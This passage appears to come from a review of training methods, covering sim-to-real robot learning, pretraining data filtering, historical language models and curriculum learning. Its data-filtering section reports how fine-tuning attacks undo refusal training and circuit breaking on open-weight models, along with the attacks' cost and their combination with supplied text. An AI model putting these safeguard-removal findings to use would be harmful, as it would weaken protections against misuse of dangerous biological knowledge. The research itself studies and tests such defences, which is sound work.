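Once measurements were available, adding random variation around the estimates made the results worse. According to Rizvi and Tomar, the widest range did poorly because a single policy that must handle every plausible pendulum is mediocre on any particular one. They limit their conclusion to cases like this one, in which the simulator has the right equations and only two numbers are unknown. Real robots also have friction, delays and contact effects that the equations leave out, and no choice of mass and length can correct for those.

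### Adding real demonstrations

Many recent projects no longer try to do all their training in simulation. In co-training, a policy learns from a mixture of simulated and real demonstrations. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, minimise a weighted sum of two errors:

total error = α × error on simulated demonstrations + (1 − α) × error on real demonstrations

The errors measure how poorly the policy predicts the demonstrated actions. In practice, α is the probability that a training example comes from the simulator. The researchers collected 50 real demonstrations for each of three tasks on a robot arm and 20 for each of three tasks on a humanoid robot. They generated thousands more in simulation by adapting a few human demonstrations to new object positions.

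Average success on the six real tasks rose from 45.3% with real demonstrations alone to 83.2% with the full mixture. Much of the increase came from one task, closing a cupboard door, where success rose from 10% to 100%. The average for the other five still rose from 52% to 80%.

The simulated demonstrations didn't have to match reality closely. Some came from an existing collection made without these tasks in mind, and adding only those brought the average to 76.8%. The camera view mattered more. Leaving the simulated camera in its default position cut success from 95% to 70% on a task in which the humanoid moved a cup. On the same task, success was highest when 99% of the examples were simulated, but it fell to as little as 60% when the share was 99.5% or more. A small share of real examples evidently had a large effect, as long as it wasn't too small.

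*Getting Out and Getting Back* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) investigates which features of the simulation matter. The robot had to pick objects off a moving conveyor belt and sort them by colour. It succeeded in 26 of 50 real trials when trained on 100 real demonstrations, and in 43 when about 1,500 simulated demonstrations were added. The 95% confidence intervals are about 39–65% and 74–93%, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck.

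The researchers also made three less realistic versions of the simulated data. A more accurate simulated world raised success by 18 percentage points on average, and more human-like movements raised it by 10. Many of the intervals in these comparisons overlap, so Liu and colleagues treat the differences as trends. In one trial the robot reached for an object much as a human demonstrator would and missed, then accelerated back along the belt and caught it. It had probably learned this recovery in simulation, since the researchers had discarded failed attempts from the real demonstrations. Movements learned in simulation work only if they have the same effect on the real robot, which would explain why the accuracy of the simulated world mattered.

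Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, looked inside the networks for an explanation. They found that successful networks represent simulated and real scenes in similar ways, so actions learned in one can carry over to the other. The representations still differ enough for the network to adapt its actions to each.

Adding real data to simulated training data can improve a robot's performance, but it does not always make up for a poor match between simulation and reality. In *Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning* (2025), a robot hand succeeded in 32.0% of real attempts after training on simulated data, 54.0% after training on real data and 71.3% after training on both, averaged over five objects. *Zero-HLM* (2026) tested a humanoid that walks and handles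 objects. It succeeded in 32 of 60 trials after training on 100 real and 800 simulated demonstrations, and in 28 after training on 100 real and 400 simulated ones. Both mixtures did worse than 800 simulated demonstrations alone. The suggested cause is that the simulated images still looked too different from the real ones.

### How well simulated success predicts real success

A simulator is also useful for deciding which policy to try on the real robot. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compares simulated and real results at several points during training. Success on the real robot generally rose with success in simulation, but the correlation was imperfect.

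*RESET* (2026) uses a language model to improve robot control programs through repeated trials in simulation, then runs the finished programs on real robots without changes. The table gives a more detailed comparison of success rates on four robots.

| Robot | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-arm Franka | 96% | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| xTrainer | 97% | 73 of 80 (91%) |
| ARX LIFT2 | 80% | 61 of 80 (76%) |
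| Unitree G1 humanoid | 84% | 13 of 40 (33%) |

For two of these robots, the researchers also recreated every real trial's starting layout in the simulator and ran the same program there. The simulated and real outcomes agreed in 95% of trials on the xTrainer and 90% on the ARX LIFT2. Based on the fixed robots, a developer might have expected about 80% from the humanoid as well, and its simulated score did not indicate the drop to 33%.

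### Why a good average is no guarantee

Such a drop is more serious when the robot has to stay within a safety limit. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) considers tasks where a policy must maximise a reward while keeping a cost, such as collisions, below a limit. Under ordinary domain randomisation, the training program checks the average cost over the simulated worlds. The paper proves that a policy can pass this check and still break the limit in reality, however close every simulator is to the real world.

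In their counterexample, a robot chooses once between two actions and then ends up permanently in one of two states. The productive state brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, while the idle state brings neither. The actions differ only in how likely they are to lead to the productive state, and ε is a small number:

| Action | Chance of the productive state in every simulator | Chance in reality |
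|---|---|---|
| Bold | ½ + ε | ½ + 2ε |
| Cautious | ½ | ½ + ε |

Let ε be 0.05, so that every simulator is wrong by 5 percentage points. Suppose each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, a common way to give less weight to the distant future. Reaching the productive state then has a total cost of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. The developer limits expected cost to 4.95.

In simulation, the bold action has an expected cost of 0.55 × 9 = 4.95, which is exactly the limit, and the cautious action has an expected cost of 4.50. Expected reward equals expected cost in this example, so training selects the bold action. In reality, the bold action's expected cost is 0.60 × 9 = 5.40, which is over the limit, while the cautious action's is 4.95, which is within it. A smaller ε shrinks the violation but doesn't remove it, as long as the developer sets the limit at the bold action's simulated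 cost.

Sampling more simulated worlds would not help, because they all underestimate the risk by the same amount. The bold action would pass even if the policy were judged by its worst simulated world. Good average performance across many simulated worlds therefore does not guarantee good performance in the real one. A guarantee requires some limit on how wrong the simulators are, which cannot be determined from the simulations alone.

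As and colleagues derived a bound that makes this requirement explicit. It resembles Ben-David and colleagues' bound on classification error:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + correction for the reality gap

The correction grows with the distance between the simulators' predictions and what really happens next, averaged over the situations the policy encounters in simulation. It also grows with how strongly future costs depend on the robot's current state. In the example, the correction is 0.45, so the bound is 4.95 + 0.45 = 5.40, which equals the real cost. A developer who knew the correction could have added it to the simulated cost and chosen the cautious action. Normally the developer doesn't know it, because calculating it requires knowledge of the real world.

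SPiDR, the researchers' training method, replaces the unknown distance with an estimate. At each step, it runs several simulators with different settings, starting each from the same state and applying the same action. It measures the spread of their predictions, multiplies it by a constant λ and adds the result to the cost. The policy then learns to avoid situations where the simulators' predictions are uncertain.

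The researchers tested this in five real trials per policy on a remote-controlled race car and ten per policy on a four-legged robot. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both machines, while the SPiDR policies stayed within it. For the four-legged robot, the cost counted the moments when any joint entered the outer part of its range, where the legs might collide, so exceeding the limit did not necessarily mean an accident.

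Two simpler remedies failed in the car experiments. In a simulated version of the test, the researchers widened the range of one throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policy still broke the limit. The training simulator lacked the tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour of the test simulator, and varying the throttle did not add them. For the real car, they trained with a stricter limit to leave a margin for error. Even with a limit of zero, the policy was unsafe, partly because the training method could not find a policy that met that limit in simulation.

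SPiDR's guarantee depends on assumptions about the real world. The spread of the predictions is a good substitute for the true error only if reality is close to the simulated worlds. If all the simulators made the same wrong prediction with complete certainty, the spread and the penalty would both be zero. The proof excludes that case by assumption. The penalty also has to be large enough, which can't be confirmed from simulation alone. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large λ on the real robot and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the limit.

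## Leaving part of the world out of the training data

Makers of simulators usually want to close the gaps between the simulator and reality, but developers of language models sometimes create gaps on purpose by filtering the training data. They do this for two main reasons. One is safety, since a model that has never read about a dangerous subject may be unable to help anyone misuse it. The other is to measure what a model can work out without having read the answer. If it has read nothing written after 1930, for example, researchers can test it on later events and inventions.

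### Filtering out dangerous biology

Safety filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that keeps its weights private can screen users' questions and the model's answers. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove such safeguards or train the model further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Developers often try to make these models safe after pretraining, by training them to refuse harmful requests or by disrupting what they have learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of further training usually undo this.

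They tried removing the knowledge from the training data instead. As a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used the facts covered by WMDP-Bio, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons, such as genetically modifying viruses.

The filter had two steps. A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on these subjects. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier then selected which of the others to remove. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

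The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained each one on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining, which used more instructional and specialised text. The strictest filter removed every document with two or more blocklist terms, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in midtraining. A milder filter applied the same rule in pretraining but used the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 4.96% of the documents.

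Neither version did noticeably worse than an unfiltered model on tests of common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss. Their models were weaker than other open models of similar size, so the experiment can't show whether filtering would make a leading model less capable.

A model can beat chance on WMDP-Bio without the relevant knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing among four answers scores 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version of the test, they measured the probability the model gave each answer separately, so that it could not compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version.

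They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on two passes through the 24,453 documents. The models remained substantially resistant throughout the 10,000 steps, which used about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after pretraining had withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of text on the forbidden subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models any of the missing knowledge.

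The attack was small in absolute terms, using about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training and taking 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing power, since the WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to make. However, they did not study how an attacker's success depends on the material's quality.

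Filtering offers no protection when the prompt contains the missing information. The researchers had another language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Filtering had removed facts about biology but not the general ability to answer questions about a passage, which the researchers wanted to keep. An agent with a search tool could find such passages itself, though its user could also search without the agent. A company that keeps its weights private might even benefit from the models' ability to use material in the prompt, because it could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material.

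Circuit breaking did prevent models from using the abstracts, and combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either alone. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Adding false documents about the dangerous subjects to the training data showed no convincing benefit over filtering.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, whereas a model can be abusive without any specialised knowledge.

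### Suppressing what the filter misses

Making a filter stricter removes more dangerous text but also more useful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reduces this problem by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. It also notes that early language models sometimes acquired knowledge that seemed absent from their training data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) keeps the dangerous text but steers what the model learns from it into a reserved part of the network, whose weights the developer later sets to zero. In a test on a model trained on Wikipedia, this method preserved more of the model's other knowledge than filtering did when both removed a similar amount of biology knowledge.

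Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. They used medicine as the unwanted subject and trained models with up to about 1 billion weights. A classifier ranked documents by their medical content, and the researchers removed the highest-ranked ones until they had cut 20% of all tokens. They then used some of the removed documents, those in the top 5%, as negative examples. In simplified form, the two kinds of training step are:

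ordinary step: new weights = old weights − η × slope of the error on permitted text

suppression step: new weights = old weights + c × η × slope of the error on medical text

Here η sets the size of each change, and c sets the strength of suppression. The slope is the direction in which the error grows fastest, so an ordinary step makes permitted text easier for the model to predict, and a suppression step makes medical text harder to predict. The training program took one suppression step after every 50 ordinary ones.

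To measure resistance, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size could. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

| Weights | Filtering documents | Filtering tokens | Unlearning after pretraining | DETER | DETER ÷ filtering documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.05 |
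| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.53 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.36 |

With suppression, the largest model thus needed more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as one with document filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. Suppression hardly changed the largest model's ability to predict general text, but it raised the model's error on general-knowledge questions by 0.16, compared with 0.03 for filtering alone. On biology questions, error rose by 0.59 with suppression and 0.44 with filtering alone. Suppression raised error on medical questions by 4.09, so most of the damage was in the subject the researchers were targeting.

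Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining text. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 0.08% of that text, the suppressed model did no worse on medical questions than the one with token filtering.

The filtered models here recovered after about 0.1 million tokens of fine-tuning, whereas those of O'Brien and colleagues withstood 300 million. The two figures measure different kinds of recovery. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, which would not help it answer specific questions about viruses. The subjects, model sizes and filters also differed. Saying that a model withstood a certain amount of fine-tuning therefore means little without specifying how recovery was tested.

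Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text, also filter training data. Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's excludes many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) says that nobody has tested whether such filtering resists tampering. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities, but without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody can tell how much the filter had limited them.

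The same tools can remove any subject from training data. *Position* (2026) warns that they could be used for censorship, and that simple keyword filters are well suited to removing particular historical events. Altering a public dataset could also affect models whose developers don't know about the change.

### Models that know nothing after a certain date

A historical language model is trained only on text from before a chosen date. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 would be much cheaper, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that this does not reliably remove later knowledge.

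In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) measured the problem by asking three modern models to predict past events using only information from before a given date. They split each model's explanation into separate claims, checked when each fact became public, and estimated how much each claim influenced the prediction. When the models could have learned the outcome in training, later facts accounted for 1.0–5.2% of the total influence. For events too recent to be in the training data, the figure was 0.2–0.6%. Giving the models a web search limited to earlier dates raised the 1.0–5.2% range to 4.7–13.1%, because some pages had the wrong date or had changed since publication.

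Training from scratch avoids both problems if the training text is clean. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text came from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works published up to then were out of copyright in the United States.

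They also had to avoid modern examples when teaching talkie to hold a conversation. They took questions and answers from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopaedias and similar works, then used a modern model, Claude, to grade talkie's replies. Its average grade for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but the grading also introduced some modern habits. An earlier version with 7 billion weights began answering in the numbered lists common on websites.

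To test talkie on the future, Levine and colleagues measured its surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The measure is bits per byte:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives to the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

A byte is roughly one English letter. If a 100-byte description scores 1.0, the model gives it a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. At 1.2 the probability is 2⁻¹²⁰, about a million times smaller. The average scores for each decade rose after the cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

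Levine and colleagues also trained a comparison model on modern web text, with the same design and amount of training computation as talkie. On average, talkie did worse on standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

A further test asked whether models that had never read about digital computers could write programs in Python. The researchers gave historical models of different sizes a few example functions in the prompt, followed by a new problem, and allowed 100 attempts at each. The historical models did far worse than their modern counterparts but slowly improved with scale. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. One prompt included a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward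 in the alphabet. The model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus, which suggests some grasp of inverse operations. Because models can use information in the prompt, filtering is ineffective against an attacker who supplies the missing text, but the same ability let the researchers study learning separately from recall of training data.

For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913. To keep modern language out of its conversational training, they accepted an answer only if each word appeared in a passage from the period or was on a short list of words such as "the" and "this". They tested it on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Measured surprise rose for events around and after the cutoffs of TypewriterLM and other historical models, whereas the modern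 model Llama 3.1 showed no such rise.

### Why old text makes scores hard to interpret

A historical model may do badly on a test for reasons unrelated to what happened after its cutoff, such as poor-quality training text. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so software had to recognise the printed characters on every page. Levine and colleagues trained models on the same works transcribed by conventional recognition software and by people. With the same amount of computation, training on the software's version gave only 30% of the performance of training on the human version. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts, which the training data is meant to exclude.

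The style of the questions also affects the results. Luo and colleagues removed questions that required modern knowledge from HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which a model chooses the best continuation of an everyday scene. They then had Claude rewrite the scenes in the language and setting of an earlier period, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

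| Model | Original test | Modern topics removed | Rewritten in old style |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-1900 (historical) | 32.3 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| talkie | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL (modern) | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

Removing modern topics made little difference, but the old style helped two of the three historical models and hurt both modern ones. The rewritten test has 2,048 questions, down from 5,362 in the previous version, so its difficulty may also have changed. That alone would not explain why the two groups' scores moved in opposite directions.

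Historical models also have less text to learn from. TypewriterLM's training went through its collection more than two and a half times. GPT-2 XL, with 1.55 billion weights, nearly matched the 13-billion-weight talkie on the original test. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could gather well over a trillion tokens of historical text, but the total supply is fixed.

How researchers question models can even reverse their ranking. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language life between 1831 and 1930. Historical models led when the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the possible answers, but they could not compete with commercial models when they had to write their own answers.

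### Rediscovering relativity

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. A developer would train a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915.

张 (2026) describes an early attempt in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that had puzzled physicists, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the lift thought experiment that had helped Einstein develop general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed, imitating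 the language of old physics without connecting the observations.

Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues in *LLMs can't jump* that failure is to be expected. Einstein had very little data that pointed to general relativity, so he could not have found it by generalising from many observations. He also could not have deduced his starting assumptions, since deduction begins from them. Zahavy thinks a language model could work out the consequences of those assumptions but is structurally incapable of inventing them.

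AI results in mathematics since then make such a firm conclusion harder to defend. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. 张 reports that the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers this real conceptual progress because the solution introduced small new abstractions, although it drew on ideas already in the literature. His own physics experiment in July was less encouraging. A model trained on simulated planetary systems, all of which followed Newton's laws, produced a different and incorrect law of gravity for each system.

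Neither outcome of the relativity test would be easy to interpret. A historical model might fail because language models cannot make such a discovery, or because it is small and learned from damaged text. The hints could also affect the result, because a researcher who knows the answer can choose exactly the observations that lead to it. A success would mean little if even one later physics text had slipped into the training data. Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a description of another model from Hla's project, states that the standard GPT-1900 includes some data from after 1900. The developer trained a stricter version for the physics work.

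### The difficulty of proving that something is absent

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, a version of talkie returned the name of Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and a list of several of his New Deal laws. Levine and colleagues had used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. The 13-billion-weight model also contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. When Willison (2026) wrote about the release in *Introducing talkie*, the weights were public but the training data were not, so outsiders could not search the data for the source of this information.

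Later text can enter the training data through an incorrect catalogue date or a modern introduction to an old book. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals that began before 1913. The catalogue gave the year of each periodical's first volume, so later volumes passed the filter.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of such errors in a collection of about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. Among 3,978 documents from outside the Polish digital libraries, Kocur found 13 scans from lending collections that hold modern editions. Their catalogue dates had raised no suspicion. Searching for modern words and years catches some later text, but it also produces false alarms. For example, "Stalin" appeared as a surname in 1914, a loan issued in 1908 ran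 until 1968, and the scanning software misread 1289 as 1989.

After training the models, Kocur found another gap. One library classified works by literary period, which doesn't show when a work was translated, so the collection included translations of Proust from the late 1930s. Kocur estimates that later text from this library makes up 0.04% to 0.38% of the collection.

A rise in the finished model's surprise at material from after the cutoff is weak evidence that the filter worked, unless it is clearly larger than the rise in comparison models that have read that material. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840, found a similar rise in models without that cutoff, including one trained on a collection that contained the history used in the test.

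Luo and colleagues also asked models directly about historical events. A strict score required the correct year and some correct information that wasn't in the question, while a lenient score required only the information. The table gives both scores as percentages.

| Model | Cutoff | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, lenient | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
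| talkie, before chat training | 1930 | 2.9 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| talkie, after chat training | 1930 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, after chat training | 1913 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900, after chat training | 1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

TimeCapsuleLLM shows no leakage, but it could hardly answer questions about events before its cutoff either, so its zero scores are weak evidence about its training data. talkie's apparent leakage tripled after chat training. Some of the increase may have come from its practice conversations with Claude, but chat training also made talkie much better at expressing what it had already learned. A model can contain leaked information that a simple question fails to bring out.

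Safety researchers have the same difficulty, which is one reason O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models after testing them with questions. A little fine-tuning tends to bring back knowledge that a model has but doesn't show, whereas missing knowledge takes longer to learn. Slow recovery is therefore evidence that the knowledge was missing, but this evidence covers only the attacks that someone has tried. O'Brien and colleagues say a different attack could probably extract more.

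A small percentage of leaked text does not guarantee safety. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the largest model with document filtering recovered after fine-tuning on about 0.0005% as many tokens as it was pretrained on, a far smaller percentage than the lowest estimate of leakage in the Polish collection. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because text scattered through pretraining probably has less effect than the same text concentrated at the end.

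The clearest evidence comes from training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the disputed material. Both safety experiments had an unfiltered model for comparison. talkie's modern counterpart doesn't provide such a comparison because it was trained on entirely different text. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes a substitute for this comparison when ordinary models are tested on past events. The method compares a model's errors on questions settled before and after its training cutoff, and adjusts for differences in difficulty using information such as people's forecasts at the time. A model's accuracy may also change with distance from the cutoff for reasons other than leakage, so the method has to separate the two effects.

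## Ordering tasks from easy to hard

A curriculum delays some training material, usually by putting easy tasks before hard ones, whereas data filtering excludes material permanently. To design a curriculum, a developer needs a measure of difficulty, such as the number of steps in a solution, and a schedule for moving from one level to the next.

The effect of ordering is easy to confuse with the effects of better data and longer training. A developer who arranges problems by difficulty may also discard those that are too hard or train for longer, and either change can help in any order. In a fair test, two copies of a model train on the same examples for the same number of weight updates, and only the order differs. Some of the largest gains credited to curricula come from experiments that also changed the problems.

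### Starting small

In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. Some sentences had clauses inside other clauses, so the network had to keep track of whether a subject was singular or plural across several intervening words. It failed when it trained on the full language from the start. Elman then divided the training into five phases. The first used 10,000 simple sentences, and each later phase replaced another quarter of them with complex ones. With this training, the network learned the grammar and performed well on new sentences.

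The network also learned the full language without easy-to-hard ordering when Elman limited its memory. He first erased the memory after every three or four words, then gradually extended the span. He suggested that a child's limited memory might be necessary for learning something as complex as language.

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, could not reproduce the advantage of starting with simple sentences. They trained similar networks 240 times on six artificial languages, most of which restricted meaning as well as grammar (for example, only dogs could bark). In both training orders, the networks made 26 passes through sets of 10,000 sentences. Starting with simple sentences was not better for any of the languages, and overall it was worse.

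Rohde and Plaut then copied Elman's language and training settings as closely as they could. Starting with the full language still gave a lower error than starting small (0.088 compared with 0.107), but their own settings had brought the error down to 0.0042. Elman's network may therefore have failed because of its settings rather than the complexity of the sentences. Starting small helped only in an extreme case where every sentence was complex and the inner clauses had no connection with the rest of the sentence. In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), they reported that simplified input did more harm as the languages became more like English. They attributed this to networks like Elman's learning short-range patterns before long-range ones anyway, which makes it unnecessary to order the input from simple to complex.

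In *Curriculum Learning*, Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) revived the idea for modern networks. They proposed that a curriculum might help training reach a solution sooner, and might also lead to a better one. They compared it to an optimisation method that starts with a smoothed version of a hard problem and gradually turns it into the real one.

### Why difficulty matters in reinforcement learning

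A model that imitates worked solutions can learn something from every example, however hard, but in reinforcement learning the model has to find the solution itself. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that the model often gets a score only at the end, for example based on whether its final answer is right.

Under group relative policy optimisation, the method Amazon uses to train software agents, a group of attempts is wasted if they all get the same score. When the model has a chance p of solving the problem and makes n independent attempts, the chance of a wasted group is:

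pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that every attempt succeeds, and the second is the chance that every attempt fails. With eight attempts, the results are:

| Success rate | Wasted groups |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 95% | 66% |

At a 50% success rate, fewer than 1 group of attempts in 100 produces no learning. At 5% or 95%, about two-thirds of the computation used for attempts produces no learning.

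Rare successes also have less effect when they occur. Under the usual formula, the absolute values of the advantages in a group of eight attempts add up to about two-thirds as much with one success as with four. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by dividing by the average distance from the mean instead of the standard deviation.

A problem's usefulness therefore changes during training. A model may solve it 1% of the time at first, then 50%, then 99%, and learns efficiently from it only in the middle period.

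### Fixed, adaptive and reverse curricula

In a fixed curriculum, the developer chooses the order of tasks before training, such as one-step problems followed by two-step problems. This is simple, but the schedule may move on too early or spend too long on problems the model has already mastered.

An adaptive curriculum uses the model's current results to choose what comes next, as automatic domain randomisation did for OpenAI's robot hand. Faro and colleagues use puzzle generators with adjustable settings, such as the number of dice in a probability question. For each problem they calculate a quantity called regret:

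regret = (1 if any attempt succeeds, otherwise 0) − share of attempts that succeed

With eight attempts, one success gives a regret of 0.875 and four give 0.5. None or all eight give zero. The training program favours settings with high average regret and often changes one slightly to create a new level. It also tries some settings at random, in case useful levels exist elsewhere.

The term reverse curriculum sometimes means training on the hardest problems first. In reinforcement learning, it can also mean going from easy to hard by working backwards from the end of a solution, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains in its review of earlier work. For example, the model might first receive nine steps of a ten-step solution and have to supply only the last. Later it receives eight steps, then seven, until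 it has to solve the whole problem.

### Changing only the order

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, tested how the order of pretraining data affects Pythia, a family of open language models. They cut a large text collection into samples of 2,048 tokens and trained models with 14 million to 410 million weights on up to 300 billion tokens. They trained one version of each model on the samples in random order and the others on samples sorted by the age at which people usually learn the words, how common the words are, or the variety of verbs.

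All the orders gave similar results up to 60 billion tokens. After that, the smaller models trained on randomly ordered text began to get worse at predicting text, and their output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a prediction, showed signs of reaching its capacity. Sorting the text largely prevented those signs in models with up to 160 million weights, but at 410 million the order made little difference. For a model with 1 billion weights, the researchers had the resources to compare only random order with sorting by verb variety, and again found smaller differences.

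The effects on grammar were uneven. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question by about 9 percentage points on average, but did not help the model with 410 million weights. Reversing that order removed much of the gain. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points. Sorting also changed when each subject appeared in training. The frequency order put computer code early and general web pages late, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject matter.

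In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, a study of post-training, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 worked mathematics problems. They compared five kinds of difficulty measure: features of the problem, such as the number of reasoning steps, and the model's surprise, confidence, uncertainty and consistency when answering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when they sorted the training problems by number of reasoning steps. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems.

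| Model | Test | Shuffled | Fewest steps first | Most steps first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | GSM8K | 53.5 | 54.3 | 56.1 |
| Gemma3-4B | MATH | 21.7 | 25.8 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 60.4 | 59.8 | 65.6 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 18.8 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | GSM8K | 62.5 | 60.4 | 70.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | MATH | 18.6 | 21.9 | 20.3 |

Putting the longest solutions first worked best on the school problems for all three models, but never on the competition problems. Each score comes from 512 questions, so its 95% margin of error is roughly 3 to 4 percentage points. The study also made hundreds of comparisons, so some of the larger differences would appear by chance. The results include clear exceptions to Jia and colleagues' claim that sorting by problem difficulty consistently beat shuffling. For example, one ordering based on the model's success rate left Mistral-7B below the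 shuffled version on all five tests.

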